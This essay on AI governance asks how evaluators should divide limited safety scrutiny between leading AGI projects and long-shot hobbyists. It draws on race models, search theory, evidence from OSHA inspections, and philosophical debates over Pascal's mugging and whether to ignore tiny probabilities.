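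With e = 1 and µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 67% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners on safety under those conditions, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

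The middle row of the table supports the claim that weak projects are more reckless. With five teams, one with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.04, so its AGI would have a 96% chance of causing a disaster. One with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.16, for an 84% chance. But the most capable team always wins at this equilibrium, because weaker teams don't cut safety by enough to overtake it. The weak team therefore wins only if all four of its rivals are weaker still, which has a probability of 0.2^4, or 0.0016, compared with 0.41 for the strong team. The overall probability of causing a disaster is about 0.0015 for the weak team and 0.34 for the strong one, which is over 200 times as high.

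In this model, weak teams do harm mainly by leading strong teams to choose less safety. The team with a capability of 0.8 would choose a safety level of 0.4 against one rival but only 0.16 against four, because it doesn't know how capable they are. If it knew, it would need to worry only about the runner-up, and a hobbyist with no prospects would not affect its choice.

### Who cuts corners

Later models mostly narrow the worry to projects that are close behind the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. The state that is behind uses the risky technology before catching up only if the two are highly adversarial and it is fairly close. A well-funded neolab might be close enough to take that risk, but FinalState was not.

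Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that risk depends only on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm behind the leader therefore adds no risk until it catches up, however fast it develops. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), gives a reason to care what rivals intend. In its model, each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, and if trust is low enough, both keep going until disaster strikes.

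*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also slow firms down, because they may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments.

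Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information also needs qualifying. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) finds that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except where a small lead in performance does much to decide the race. States cut safety drastically when they learn they are close, but compete less when they learn they are far apart. If that carries over to companies, publishing reliable evidence that a long shot is far from AGI could make its rivals slightly safer.

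There is little direct evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people playing a race game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe moves raised the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Players were no safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

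Exploratory analysis suggested that players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often. The effect was statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). It also seemed to disappear or even reverse among players who had just made an unsafe move. The opponent's last move was a much better predictor, which suggests that people copy a reckless rival more reliably than they take risks because they are behind. The game also left out the main feature of an AGI catastrophe, because each player's risk-taking endangered only that player.

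### What makes one project's AGI worse than another's

If every project's AGI would do about the same harm, an inspector can't rank the projects by harm and has to rank them by their odds of success. MIRI's premise that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, comes close to this case. A hobbyist's version would be hardly worse than Google DeepMind's, so an inspector who accepts the premise should spend most of the time at Google DeepMind, which is more likely to succeed.

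Precautions are the most obvious difference between projects. Most projects in the 2020 survey had no dedicated safety work, but this raises the harm they would do if they worked only to the extent that safety work is effective at the projects that do it. Security may matter as much, because a developer whose controllable AGI is stolen has no say in how the thieves use it. Small teams presumably have weaker security, though they also attract fewer thieves, and Bergal doubted that even large organisations could protect their software from well-resourced thieves.

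A project that publishes its weights deliberately gives up control of them. After that, the harm depends on the least careful person who downloads them. Whether a project plans to publish is probably the easiest difference between projects for an outsider to check, because developers often announce their release plans and have a record of earlier releases.

Conditional harm also depends on how well other people can defend themselves by the time a project succeeds. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders could win eventually, attackers may get the new systems before defenders have finished using them to fix every weakness. Bergal adds that even if someone builds safe AGI first, it may not give defenders enough of an advantage over the unsafe AGI that soon follows.

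Hobbyists are probably less dangerous than they look, because a hobbyist is most likely to succeed once AGI has become easy to build, and by then the leading projects have probably had it for a while. Suppose a hobbyist's AGI would have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if it came first, but 20% if others already had AGI and had used it to build defences. If it would come first in one in twenty of the cases where the hobbyist succeeds, the chance of catastrophe given success is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 20% = 23.5%. A project with an unusual technique is more worrying, because it might succeed while everyone else was still far away. If it would come first half the time, the same estimates give 55%. Someone looking for the projects that would do most harm if they worked should therefore ask about unusual methods and plans to publish weights, as well as about safety policies.

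### Harm from partial success

All these calculations assume a project either builds AGI or produces nothing. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, notes a similar gap in legal definitions of AI, some of which leave out systems that don't achieve their goals. A self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians is one such system, and it can be dangerous because it doesn't work. An AGI project can also fall short in other dangerous ways. For example, its system might be too unreliable to run a company but still able to hack into its computers.

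The simplest correction is to add a second term:

expected harm = p × h + q × g,

where q is the chance of a harmful by-product and g is the harm it would do. Take a project with a one-in-a-million chance of building an AGI that would do 1,000 units of harm. The first term is 0.001. If the project also has a 2% chance of producing a hacking tool that does 1 unit of harm, the second term is 0.02, which is twenty times larger. For many long shots, then, most of the expected harm may come from things that fall well short of AGI. Schuett recommends writing rules around the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause particular risks. A rule about hacking tools would cover this one whether or not anyone took the project's larger ambitions seriously.

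A failing project's by-product can also be an idea. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If a failing project published an improvement of that size, a developer with about $140 million could train a model that used to cost $1 billion. Even if the project never came near AGI, it would have brought every developer who read the paper closer, including the careless ones. To catch this in advance, an examiner would have to look at what the project has built and what it intends to publish.

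## The case for going where scrutiny changes most

Ranking projects by odds, harm or the product of the two leaves out whether scrutiny would make any difference. Suppose a company has a good chance of building a dangerous AGI, but its managers ignore everything an examiner tells them. Its expected harm is large, but another month of examination would remove none of it. A ten-person company with a much lower chance might fix a serious flaw on the day someone points it out. Someone who allocates scrutiny by marginal effect would send the examiner to the small company, where another month would remove more expected harm.

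### The allocation rule

Let x be the amount of scrutiny a project gets, and assume that each extra unit removes the same fraction of whatever expected harm is left. After x units, the project's remaining expected harm is

p × h × exp(−a × x),

where a measures how well scrutiny works at that project. If a = 1, one unit removes 63% of the harm and another unit removes 63% of the remainder. If a = 0.1, one unit removes a little under 10%.

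The examiner has a fixed total of x to divide and wants the sum of the remaining harm across all projects to be as small as possible. At any point, a little more scrutiny of a project removes harm at a rate of a × p × h × exp(−a × x) per unit, which is its marginal effect. If two projects have different rates, the examiner can lower the total by moving some scrutiny to the one with the higher rate. At the best split no such move is left, so every project that gets any scrutiny has the same rate, λ. Setting the rate equal to λ and solving for x gives

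x = (1/a) × ln(a × p × h ÷ λ).

If a × p × h is smaller than λ, the answer is negative and the project gets no scrutiny, because even the first unit would do more good elsewhere. A larger scrutiny budget lowers λ, so more projects qualify.

Because of the logarithm, scrutiny rises much more slowly than expected harm. With a = 1, a project with ten times the expected harm of another gets only 2.3 more units of scrutiny. The amount also depends on a, which measures how well scrutiny works. A project gets no scrutiny if scrutiny hardly works on it, possibly a lot if it works moderately well, and only a little if it works very well.

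The rule comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. He asked how a searcher with limited time should divide it between areas of sea that might contain an enemy submarine or a downed pilot. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) sets out the derivation. Navigation is imperfect, so a searcher keeps crossing water already covered, and the chance of missing a target falls exponentially with the distance travelled. In Koopman's problem, p is the probability that the target is in a given area, and a is the width the searcher can see divided by the size of the area. Minimising the chance of missing the target is then the same calculation as minimising expected harm with h = 1. Engler extends the calculation to any number of areas and finds the same cut-off, below which an area gets no search.

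Koopman's original report was confidential, but he published a reworked version of one chapter in *The Theory of Search* (1957). He had also shown that a searcher loses nothing by working in stages. If the first search fails and more time becomes available, the best plan is to bring the total time spent on each area up to what it would have been if the searcher had planned for all the time at the start. An examiner can therefore spend each new hour where it will have the most effect, without knowing next year's budget.

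### Three leaders and a hundred long shots

Suppose three leaders each have odds of 0.2 and 100 long shots each have odds of 0.001. Every project has h = 1 and a = 1. There are 20 units of scrutiny, which is a staff of 20 if a unit is one person working for a year. Before any scrutiny, the expected harm is 0.7, and the leaders account for 0.6 of it.

Scrutiny of a leader initially removes 0.2 units of harm per unit of scrutiny, against 0.001 for a long shot. The leaders therefore get all the scrutiny until each has ln(200), or 5.30 units, at which point their rate has also fallen to 0.001. That takes 15.9 units, and all 103 projects share the remaining 4.1 equally. Each leader ends up with about 5.34 units and each long shot with 0.04, which is about nine working days.

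| How the examiner divides 20 units | Each leader | Each long shot | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 5.34 | 0.04 | 0.0990 |
| In proportion to odds | 5.71 | 0.03 | 0.0992 |
| Leaders only | 6.67 | 0 | 0.1008 |
| Equally | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.5765 |

If the projects differ only in their odds of success, concentrating scrutiny on the leaders is nearly the best policy. An equal split leaves nearly six times as much harm as the best split. Dividing scrutiny in proportion to the odds is almost perfect, and even ignoring the long shots altogether is less than 2% worse than the best split.

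After the best split, each project has about 0.00096 of expected harm left, whether it is a leader or a long shot. The long shots account for 97% of what remains because there are 100 of them and only three leaders. Moving people from the leaders to the long shots would still increase total expected harm. If the examiner took one unit of work from the leaders and spread it over all the long shots, the long shots' harm would fall by 0.00096 and the leaders' would rise by 0.00114. Each long shot needs its own examination, and a full year of work on one would remove only about 0.0006, because it had so little expected harm at the start.

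The 97% also assumes, optimistically, that enough scrutiny can remove almost all of a project's expected harm. With a = 1, 5.34 units remove 99.5% of a leader's, and it would be surprising if five people could do that in a year. If scrutiny could remove at most half of any project's harm, the best split would be the same, but it would leave an expected harm of 0.40, three-quarters of it from the leaders.

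The example also assumes that the 20 units are all the scrutiny there is. If others already give each leader six units, the next unit there removes harm at a rate of only 0.0005, half the rate at an unexamined long shot. A new organisation with one unit should then put all of it into long shots. METR and other evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which is a good reason for a newcomer to look elsewhere, though nobody knows whether the present effort is close to six units.

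### A cheap check and a wrong estimate

The best split is quite different if there is a way to make a long shot safer with little effort. Suppose a check that takes 0.02 units, or four to five days' work, halves a long shot's expected harm. Ordinary scrutiny would remove only 2% for the same effort. Checking all 100 long shots takes two units and cuts their combined harm from 0.1 to 0.05. The other 18 units give each leader six, which cuts the leaders' combined harm to 0.0015. The total falls to about 0.051, roughly half of what the best split left before. Even if each check took six times as much effort, or 0.12 units, the total would still be only 0.092. The case for checking every project therefore depends on having a check that works this well with so little effort.

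Misjudging a project's odds does far more damage than splitting scrutiny poorly. Suppose a project counted among the long shots really has odds of 0.2. An examiner who doesn't know this gives it 0.04 units like the others, so nearly all its expected harm remains and total expected harm is about 0.29. An examiner who knew would treat it as a fourth leader and give each of the four five units, which would bring the total down to 0.104.

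Knowing that one of the hundred is badly underrated hardly helps if the examiner doesn't know which one. The examiner can then do no better than give all of them slightly more scrutiny, which leaves 0.287. Using half the budget to find the right one would be better, since dividing the other ten units between the four strong projects would leave 0.165. The formula takes p as given, so it leaves out scrutiny meant to find out what p is, which in this example would be the best use of the examiner's time.

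### A test on workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a similar problem. It has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces, and together with state agencies it can visit less than 1% of them. From 1999 to 2014, one of its programmes sent inspectors to workplaces that had reported high injury rates two years earlier. Each year, OSHA put the worst 3,500 or so on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary list. When a local office could not inspect its whole list, software picked workplaces from it at random.

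Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used that lottery in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* to compare workplaces randomly drawn for inspection with similar ones that were not. The lists they used, from 2001 to 2010, had 6,977 entries that the software drew for inspection and 9,164 that it did not. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They value that at about $125,000, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

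They then estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented at other workplaces. Using half of the randomised sample, they trained one model to predict how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. They tested both on the other half. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results, relative to what the programme actually achieved:

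- Inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many.
- Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many.
- Inspecting those with the largest estimated effect would have prevented 2.2 times as many.

Predicted injuries correspond to p × h, and the estimated effect corresponds to a × p × h. So most of the gain came from a better estimate of expected harm, and very little from estimating where inspections work best. In the study's online appendix, Johnson and colleagues found that ranking by predicted injuries did at least as well as ranking by effect for the lists from 2007 to 2010. Inspections chosen by predicted injuries prevented 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year per workplace, against 0.6 to 0.7 for those chosen by effect, though the margins of error overlap widely.

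In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) explain that a workplace with a bad record may not be dangerous today, and that the most dangerous workplaces don't necessarily respond best to a visit. Their results suggest that the first problem, outdated records, was the bigger one. Conversable Economist points out that the four-year average captured most of the gain and is much easier to explain to an employer than a machine-learning model. But every workplace on the lists already had an injury rate well above average, so the comparison can't show how a regulator should choose between a very dangerous workplace and one that is almost certainly harmless. That choice is closer to the one between a leading AGI project and a long shot.

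The 9% estimate is also uncertain. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the researchers' preregistered analysis found only 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, a 4% fall that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The two estimates probably differ partly because 28% of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery were inspected within four years anyway, and the preregistered analysis did not correct for this.

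A separate study, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), found no statistically significant effect from inspections or from letters warning employers about their injury rates. But it could rule out only reductions of more than 40% from inspections and 22% from letters, so its results are consistent with a 9% effect and aren't evidence that these measures don't work. Even with OSHA's lottery, thousands of visits and yearly injury counts, researchers could barely measure an effect.

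Fear of inspection seems to have done little to reduce injuries. Workplaces just above the cut-off for the primary list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. But when Johnson and colleagues compared uninspected workplaces on either side of the cut-off, they found no difference in later injuries. This may be because OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived. AI developers often know that they are above a threshold, so they might change their behavior before anyone visits.

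### When the projects most in need gain least

At OSHA, inspections prevented the most harm in roughly the places where the most harm was expected, but that isn't always so. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two randomised trials with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. Some students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their federal financial aid before a deadline. In the first year, the reminders raised the share who renewed on time from 37% to 43%.

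Athey and colleagues found that reminders did the most for students with a middling chance of renewing, and that a college would do very poorly by reminding only those least likely to renew. Many of the middling students only needed a push, but a reminder was little use to a student who had already dropped out. Reminding the best-chosen half of students achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. If a letter from a safety evaluator works like a reminder, it may do the most good at companies that care about safety but haven't yet acted, and very little for someone as confident as FinalState.

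Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used five randomised trials to compare choosing people by need with choosing them by estimated effect. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. With the data a policymaker would really have, choosing by estimated effect clearly did better only for small classes. Sharma and Wilder then made the estimates accurate by giving their model some of the outcomes in advance. Choosing by effect then did better in all five trials, and it usually still did better when they deliberately biased the estimates. Choosing by effect is therefore right in principle, but it needs information that people rarely have.

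### Estimating a for an AI project

Nobody has that kind of information about AGI projects. No lottery decides which projects get examined, and there is no yearly count of catastrophes to compare. Evaluators can count the flaws they find, but finding a flaw reduces harm only if someone then fixes it or stops the project.

Regulators have trouble even with the narrower question of whether a test is justified. EU law requires any test demanded of a company to be proportionate, so a regulator has to weigh what the test would reveal against the burden it imposes. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that the European Commission held about testing the most advanced models, and finds no settled method for doing this.

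One way to make progress is to break a danger into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this for cyberattacks, with and without help from AI, so that defenders can find the steps where an attack is easiest to stop. It also proposes using such models to decide which risks to assess first. Such a model could give a rough value of *a* for a particular defence against a particular attack. Listing the steps by which an AGI that doesn't exist yet might cause a catastrophe seems much harder.

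Moderate errors in estimating a may not matter much. In the worked example, suppose scrutiny of leaders works only half as well as the examiner thinks, with a = 0.5. The original split then leaves 0.138 of harm, while an examiner who knew the true value would leave 0.121. That examiner would give the leaders more scrutiny, because each would still have a lot of harm left after 5.34 units. But if a at one leader were as low as 0.004, the first unit would remove only 0.4% of its harm, and the right amount of scrutiny would be zero. That leader would then get no scrutiny despite holding most of the remaining harm in the example. This is the case of the managers who ignore every finding. Such a project probably needs a regulator who can order it to stop rather than another evaluator.

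The exponential curve is a guess too. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some others, and gave a solution for other curves. An examiner may need weeks to understand a project's code before finding anything wrong with it. In that case, spending nine days on each long shot would achieve nothing, and the examiner would do better to study a few properly or skip them all.

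The formula also assumes only one kind of scrutiny. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies the same rule within a single AI system, where a company can spend money on making failures rarer or less harmful. The company should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each goal prevents the same loss. The paper concludes that companies running highly automated systems should shift money towards limiting the damage, because failures in those systems are more likely to lead to harm. That doesn't follow from the formula alone, since preventing a failure is also worth more when failures are more likely to lead to harm.

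Finally, the sum treats each project's odds as independent, although a success or a shortcut at one project can change the odds for the others.

### Side effects of scrutiny

Scrutiny can also change a project's odds, which the formula holds fixed. If a respected evaluator examines an unknown company's system and finds no serious problems, the company can tell investors so and may find it easier to raise money and hire people. Suppose an examination reduces a long shot's conditional harm by 20%, but the favourable report doubles its odds from 0.001 to 0.002. Its expected harm rises from 0.001 to 0.0016. Even a 25% rise in its odds would cancel the benefit. A leader with billions of dollars gains much less from one more good report, so this problem mostly affects long shots.

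Evaluators could reduce it by keeping their findings private, or by forbidding companies to use them in fundraising. But an unfavorable report can't warn investors away if it is private. And if scrutiny is voluntary, the small companies that ask for it may well be the ones that most want the endorsement.

Scrutiny can also protect the leaders from competition, because the cost of complying weighs more on small companies. If an examination costs a company $2 million, that is 0.02% of a year's spending for a leader that spends $10 billion, but a tenth of all the money a neolab with $20 million has. Mougan and colleagues say that regulators should judge the burden relative to a company's size and start with cheap tests. In their example, a regulator tests whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The cheapest of three tests gives the model the piece of code that contains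 the flaw. The regulator can stop there if the model fails, since it is then unlikely to manage a real attack. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, so a model that passes gets a more realistic and more expensive test.

It is hard to say whether protecting the leaders raises expected harm. In most versions of the race model, fewer teams meant less risk, so driving out small competitors might make a catastrophe less likely. But it would also protect a careless leader from a more careful newcomer and leave fewer groups in control of a powerful technology.

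The leaders could gain an advantage even if no law favoured them. If big customers or insurers start to demand an independent assessment, a company that can't get one may be unable to sell its product. The best split in the worked example gives four-fifths of all scrutiny to three companies, which would leave few evaluators free to do a full assessment of a newcomer. To avoid this, evaluators could set aside some time for newcomers who ask, even though the formula would assign those hours to the leaders.

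## The case for ignoring very small chances

The allocation formula gives a project no scrutiny only when the time would do more good elsewhere. With a large enough budget, examiners would review even the least promising hobbyist's project. Some philosophers go further and think people should ignore any possibility below a certain probability, whatever is at stake. A regulator who agreed would pick a cut-off, such as one in a million, and never examine a project with lower odds of success. The main argument for this view is that anyone who takes every chance seriously can be persuaded to do almost anything.

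### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

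The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a quadrillionth of 3^^^^3 is still, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. Treating wilder claims as less likely doesn't help much. One formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Since a short program can describe a gigantic number, the threatened harm can grow far faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would base every decision on such remote possibilities. He said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution.

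*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, who had argued for believing in God because the possible reward was infinite. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet, but Pascal refuses because the mugger is much less likely to have 20,000 livres than to repay 100.

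The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal gives odds of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has them and will keep any promise, however generous. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. At those odds, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. He could refuse earlier because the odds fell faster than the reward rose, but now he has accepted a single probability for promises of every size.

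A hobbyist building AGI asks for nothing and can't increase the possible harm by naming a bigger number. If we count only people alive today, his AGI could kill at most about 8 billion. A one-in-ten-million chance of that amounts to 800 expected deaths and a one-in-ten-billion chance to 0.8, and we can reason about numbers of this size without a new theory of rationality.

If future people count too, and extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of a million lives. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, describes how longtermists, who think the far future matters most, can use such reasoning to put tiny chances of affecting it ahead of present needs. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger uses it to ask for a free pint in a pub. His argument relies on the realistic but minuscule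 chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's future, rather than on magic.

### Rounding down to zero

One remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, as *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) recounts. Monton defends the idea, which he calls Nicolausian discounting, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019).

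One of Monton's examples is the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Someone who maximises expected winnings should pay any price to play, although the chance of winning more than $1,000 is only one in 512. Monton argues that people who follow expected utility in such cases will very probably end up poor, or worse, for no good reason.

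The usual defence of expected value is that average results approach it when someone takes the same bet often enough. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* reports Monton's reply that people live only once and don't have time for enough bets. Suppose an examiner looks at a new hobbyist every working day for 30 years, and each hobbyist has a one in ten billion chance of building AGI. The chance that any of them would succeed is less than one in a million.

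Wilkinson replies that this suits selfish choices better than moral ones. Many people's decisions together shape how the world goes, so a policy that almost never does any good when one person follows it may still do good when everyone does. That is a fair answer for moderately small chances, but at one in ten billion, the examiners would need more than a million such careers before they could expect to find one success, and they would run out of people to examine before then.

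Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, rejected a related argument in May 2012, the month of the FinalState thread. Supporters of the Singularity Institute had told him that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made it worth funding. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging and noted that the institute's most prominent people, including Yudkowsky, also rejected the argument. He still thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but he argued that high stakes couldn't make up for weak arguments and an organisation he thought ill-suited to its task.

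There is also a strategic reason to refuse. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if a person gives in to an unfounded claim because the number in it is big enough, others will hear about it and more people will make such claims. An evaluator who visited everyone announcing a homemade AGI would presumably attract pranksters and founders looking for an endorsement. But this isn't a reason to treat small chances as zero, since someone who follows expected value would also count the harm of encouraging more claims. It is also a weak reason not to examine a project that has made no announcement.

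### Parfit's nuclear engineer

The philosopher Derek Parfit counted ignoring very small chances among the mistakes in moral mathematics he described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but he thought a nuclear engineer should certainly consider the same chance of killing a million people. He also argued that small chances matter when people take them many times. If many reactors each have many components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, there will soon be a catastrophe.

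If 100 reactors each had 1,000 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 10% chance of catastrophe each day and a 63% chance within ten days. An engineer who ignored one-in-a-million chances would approve all 100,000 components.

Both of Parfit's reasons apply to AGI projects, because the stakes are enormous and many people are trying. But they don't make every tiny chance worth considering. If each component's daily chance of failure were one in 10 quadrillion, the figure Pascal gave the mugger, the same reactors would run for about 270 million years before anyone should expect a catastrophe. Repetition makes a small chance important only if there are enough repetitions, and the size of the population limits how many hobbyists can try to build AGI.

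### What counts as one chance

Parfit's reactors also reveal a technical flaw in discounting, which is that the result depends on how chances are grouped. Suppose the cut-off is one in 10,000, and 1,000 hobbyists each have a one-in-100,000 chance of building AGI. Each is below the cut-off, but together they have about a 1% chance, which is 100 times the cut-off. Conversely, a company with a one-in-5,000 chance of success over ten years is above the cut-off, but its chance in any particular month is only about one in 600,000. A regulator who discounts small chances needs a reason to count by project rather than by month, country or technique, and the rule includes no such reason.

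Pruss (2022) gives an example of a lottery that is clearly worth playing even though every possible outcome has a very small probability. Players who ignore all such outcomes have nothing left to evaluate. They could stop ignoring outcomes once the ignored probabilities add up to the cut-off, but they would have to decide whether to start with the best outcomes, the worst or those in the middle. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that people who ignore small chances need a procedure for telling which unlikely outcomes they may ignore, and that one kind of procedure leads back to the verdicts they wanted to avoid.

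Treating a chance as exactly zero also causes problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who do this will refuse every bet on the possibility. A regulator who set FinalState's chance of success at zero couldn't justify even a one-minute email to him about the safety of his AGI.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version of the rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks a choice's possible results from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, except to break ties. A result falls in the bad tail only if the total probability of everything at least that bad is below the cut-off. So if each of the 1,000 hobbyists could cause the same catastrophe, their chances count together.

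But tail discounting gives a regulator little reason to ignore long shots. If the leading companies already create a 10% chance of human extinction, extinction is far too likely to fall in the tail. If a hobbyist then raises that chance by one in ten million, the increase gets practically the same weight as it would under expected value. Tail discounting would justify ignoring him only if the total risk of a catastrophe that bad, from all sources, were below the cut-off.

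A regulator could instead apply the cut-off to how much a decision changes the probability of extinction. Examining the hobbyist has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing extinction, so the regulator may ignore him. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) finds that this approach creates problems for groups. In an example from a summary of Kosonen's argument, an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. Suppose there are 100,000 defences, each with a one-in-50,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, and the cut-off is again one in 10,000. Anyone deciding whether to use a single defence would not use it. If everyone reasons this way, the asteroid hits, although using all the defences would have had an 86% chance of stopping it.

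Kosonen therefore considers a repair called collective difference-making, in which each person looks at the chance that the group's choices together will make a difference. This gives the right answer for the asteroid, and it would have evaluators consider hobbyists together. But someone still has to decide who belongs to the group, which is the same problem as before. It is also unclear why someone who cares only about results should look at what the group might achieve instead of what their own choice would change.

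### Fifty thousand good trades

Another objection applies however one groups the cases. In Beckstead and Thomas's story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten times as many years, with a slightly lower chance of working, and then repeats the offer.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
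| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, since it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth. But someone who accepts every trade gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must accept one of three unattractive conclusions. A timid theory sometimes rejects a larger prize that comes with extra risk, no matter how large the prize or how small the extra risk. A reckless theory gives up any certain good for a chance of a large enough one, however tiny the chance. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

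Ignoring chances below a cut-off produces odd results. If the cut-off is one in a million, a project with a 1.01-in-a-million chance of killing one person deserves more attention than one with a 0.99-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Discounting is also a form of what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, which they think is even less plausible for bad outcomes than for good ones.

Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism, and defends it without assuming that people should maximise expected value. He thinks the intuition against it is unreliable because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as willing to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than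 one with no risk.

He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt, influence their choices. For example, if there is a limit to how good the world can be, and good lives in the distant past have already brought it close to that limit, then helping people today achieves almost nothing. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this type of argument, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of it against Russell's later objections.

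Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under some very plausible assumptions, a reckless person must think some gambles are better than all of the gambles' possible outcomes. Such a person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* says that the conviction that fanaticism is wrong grows stronger with reflection, which makes it harder to dismiss as a bias.

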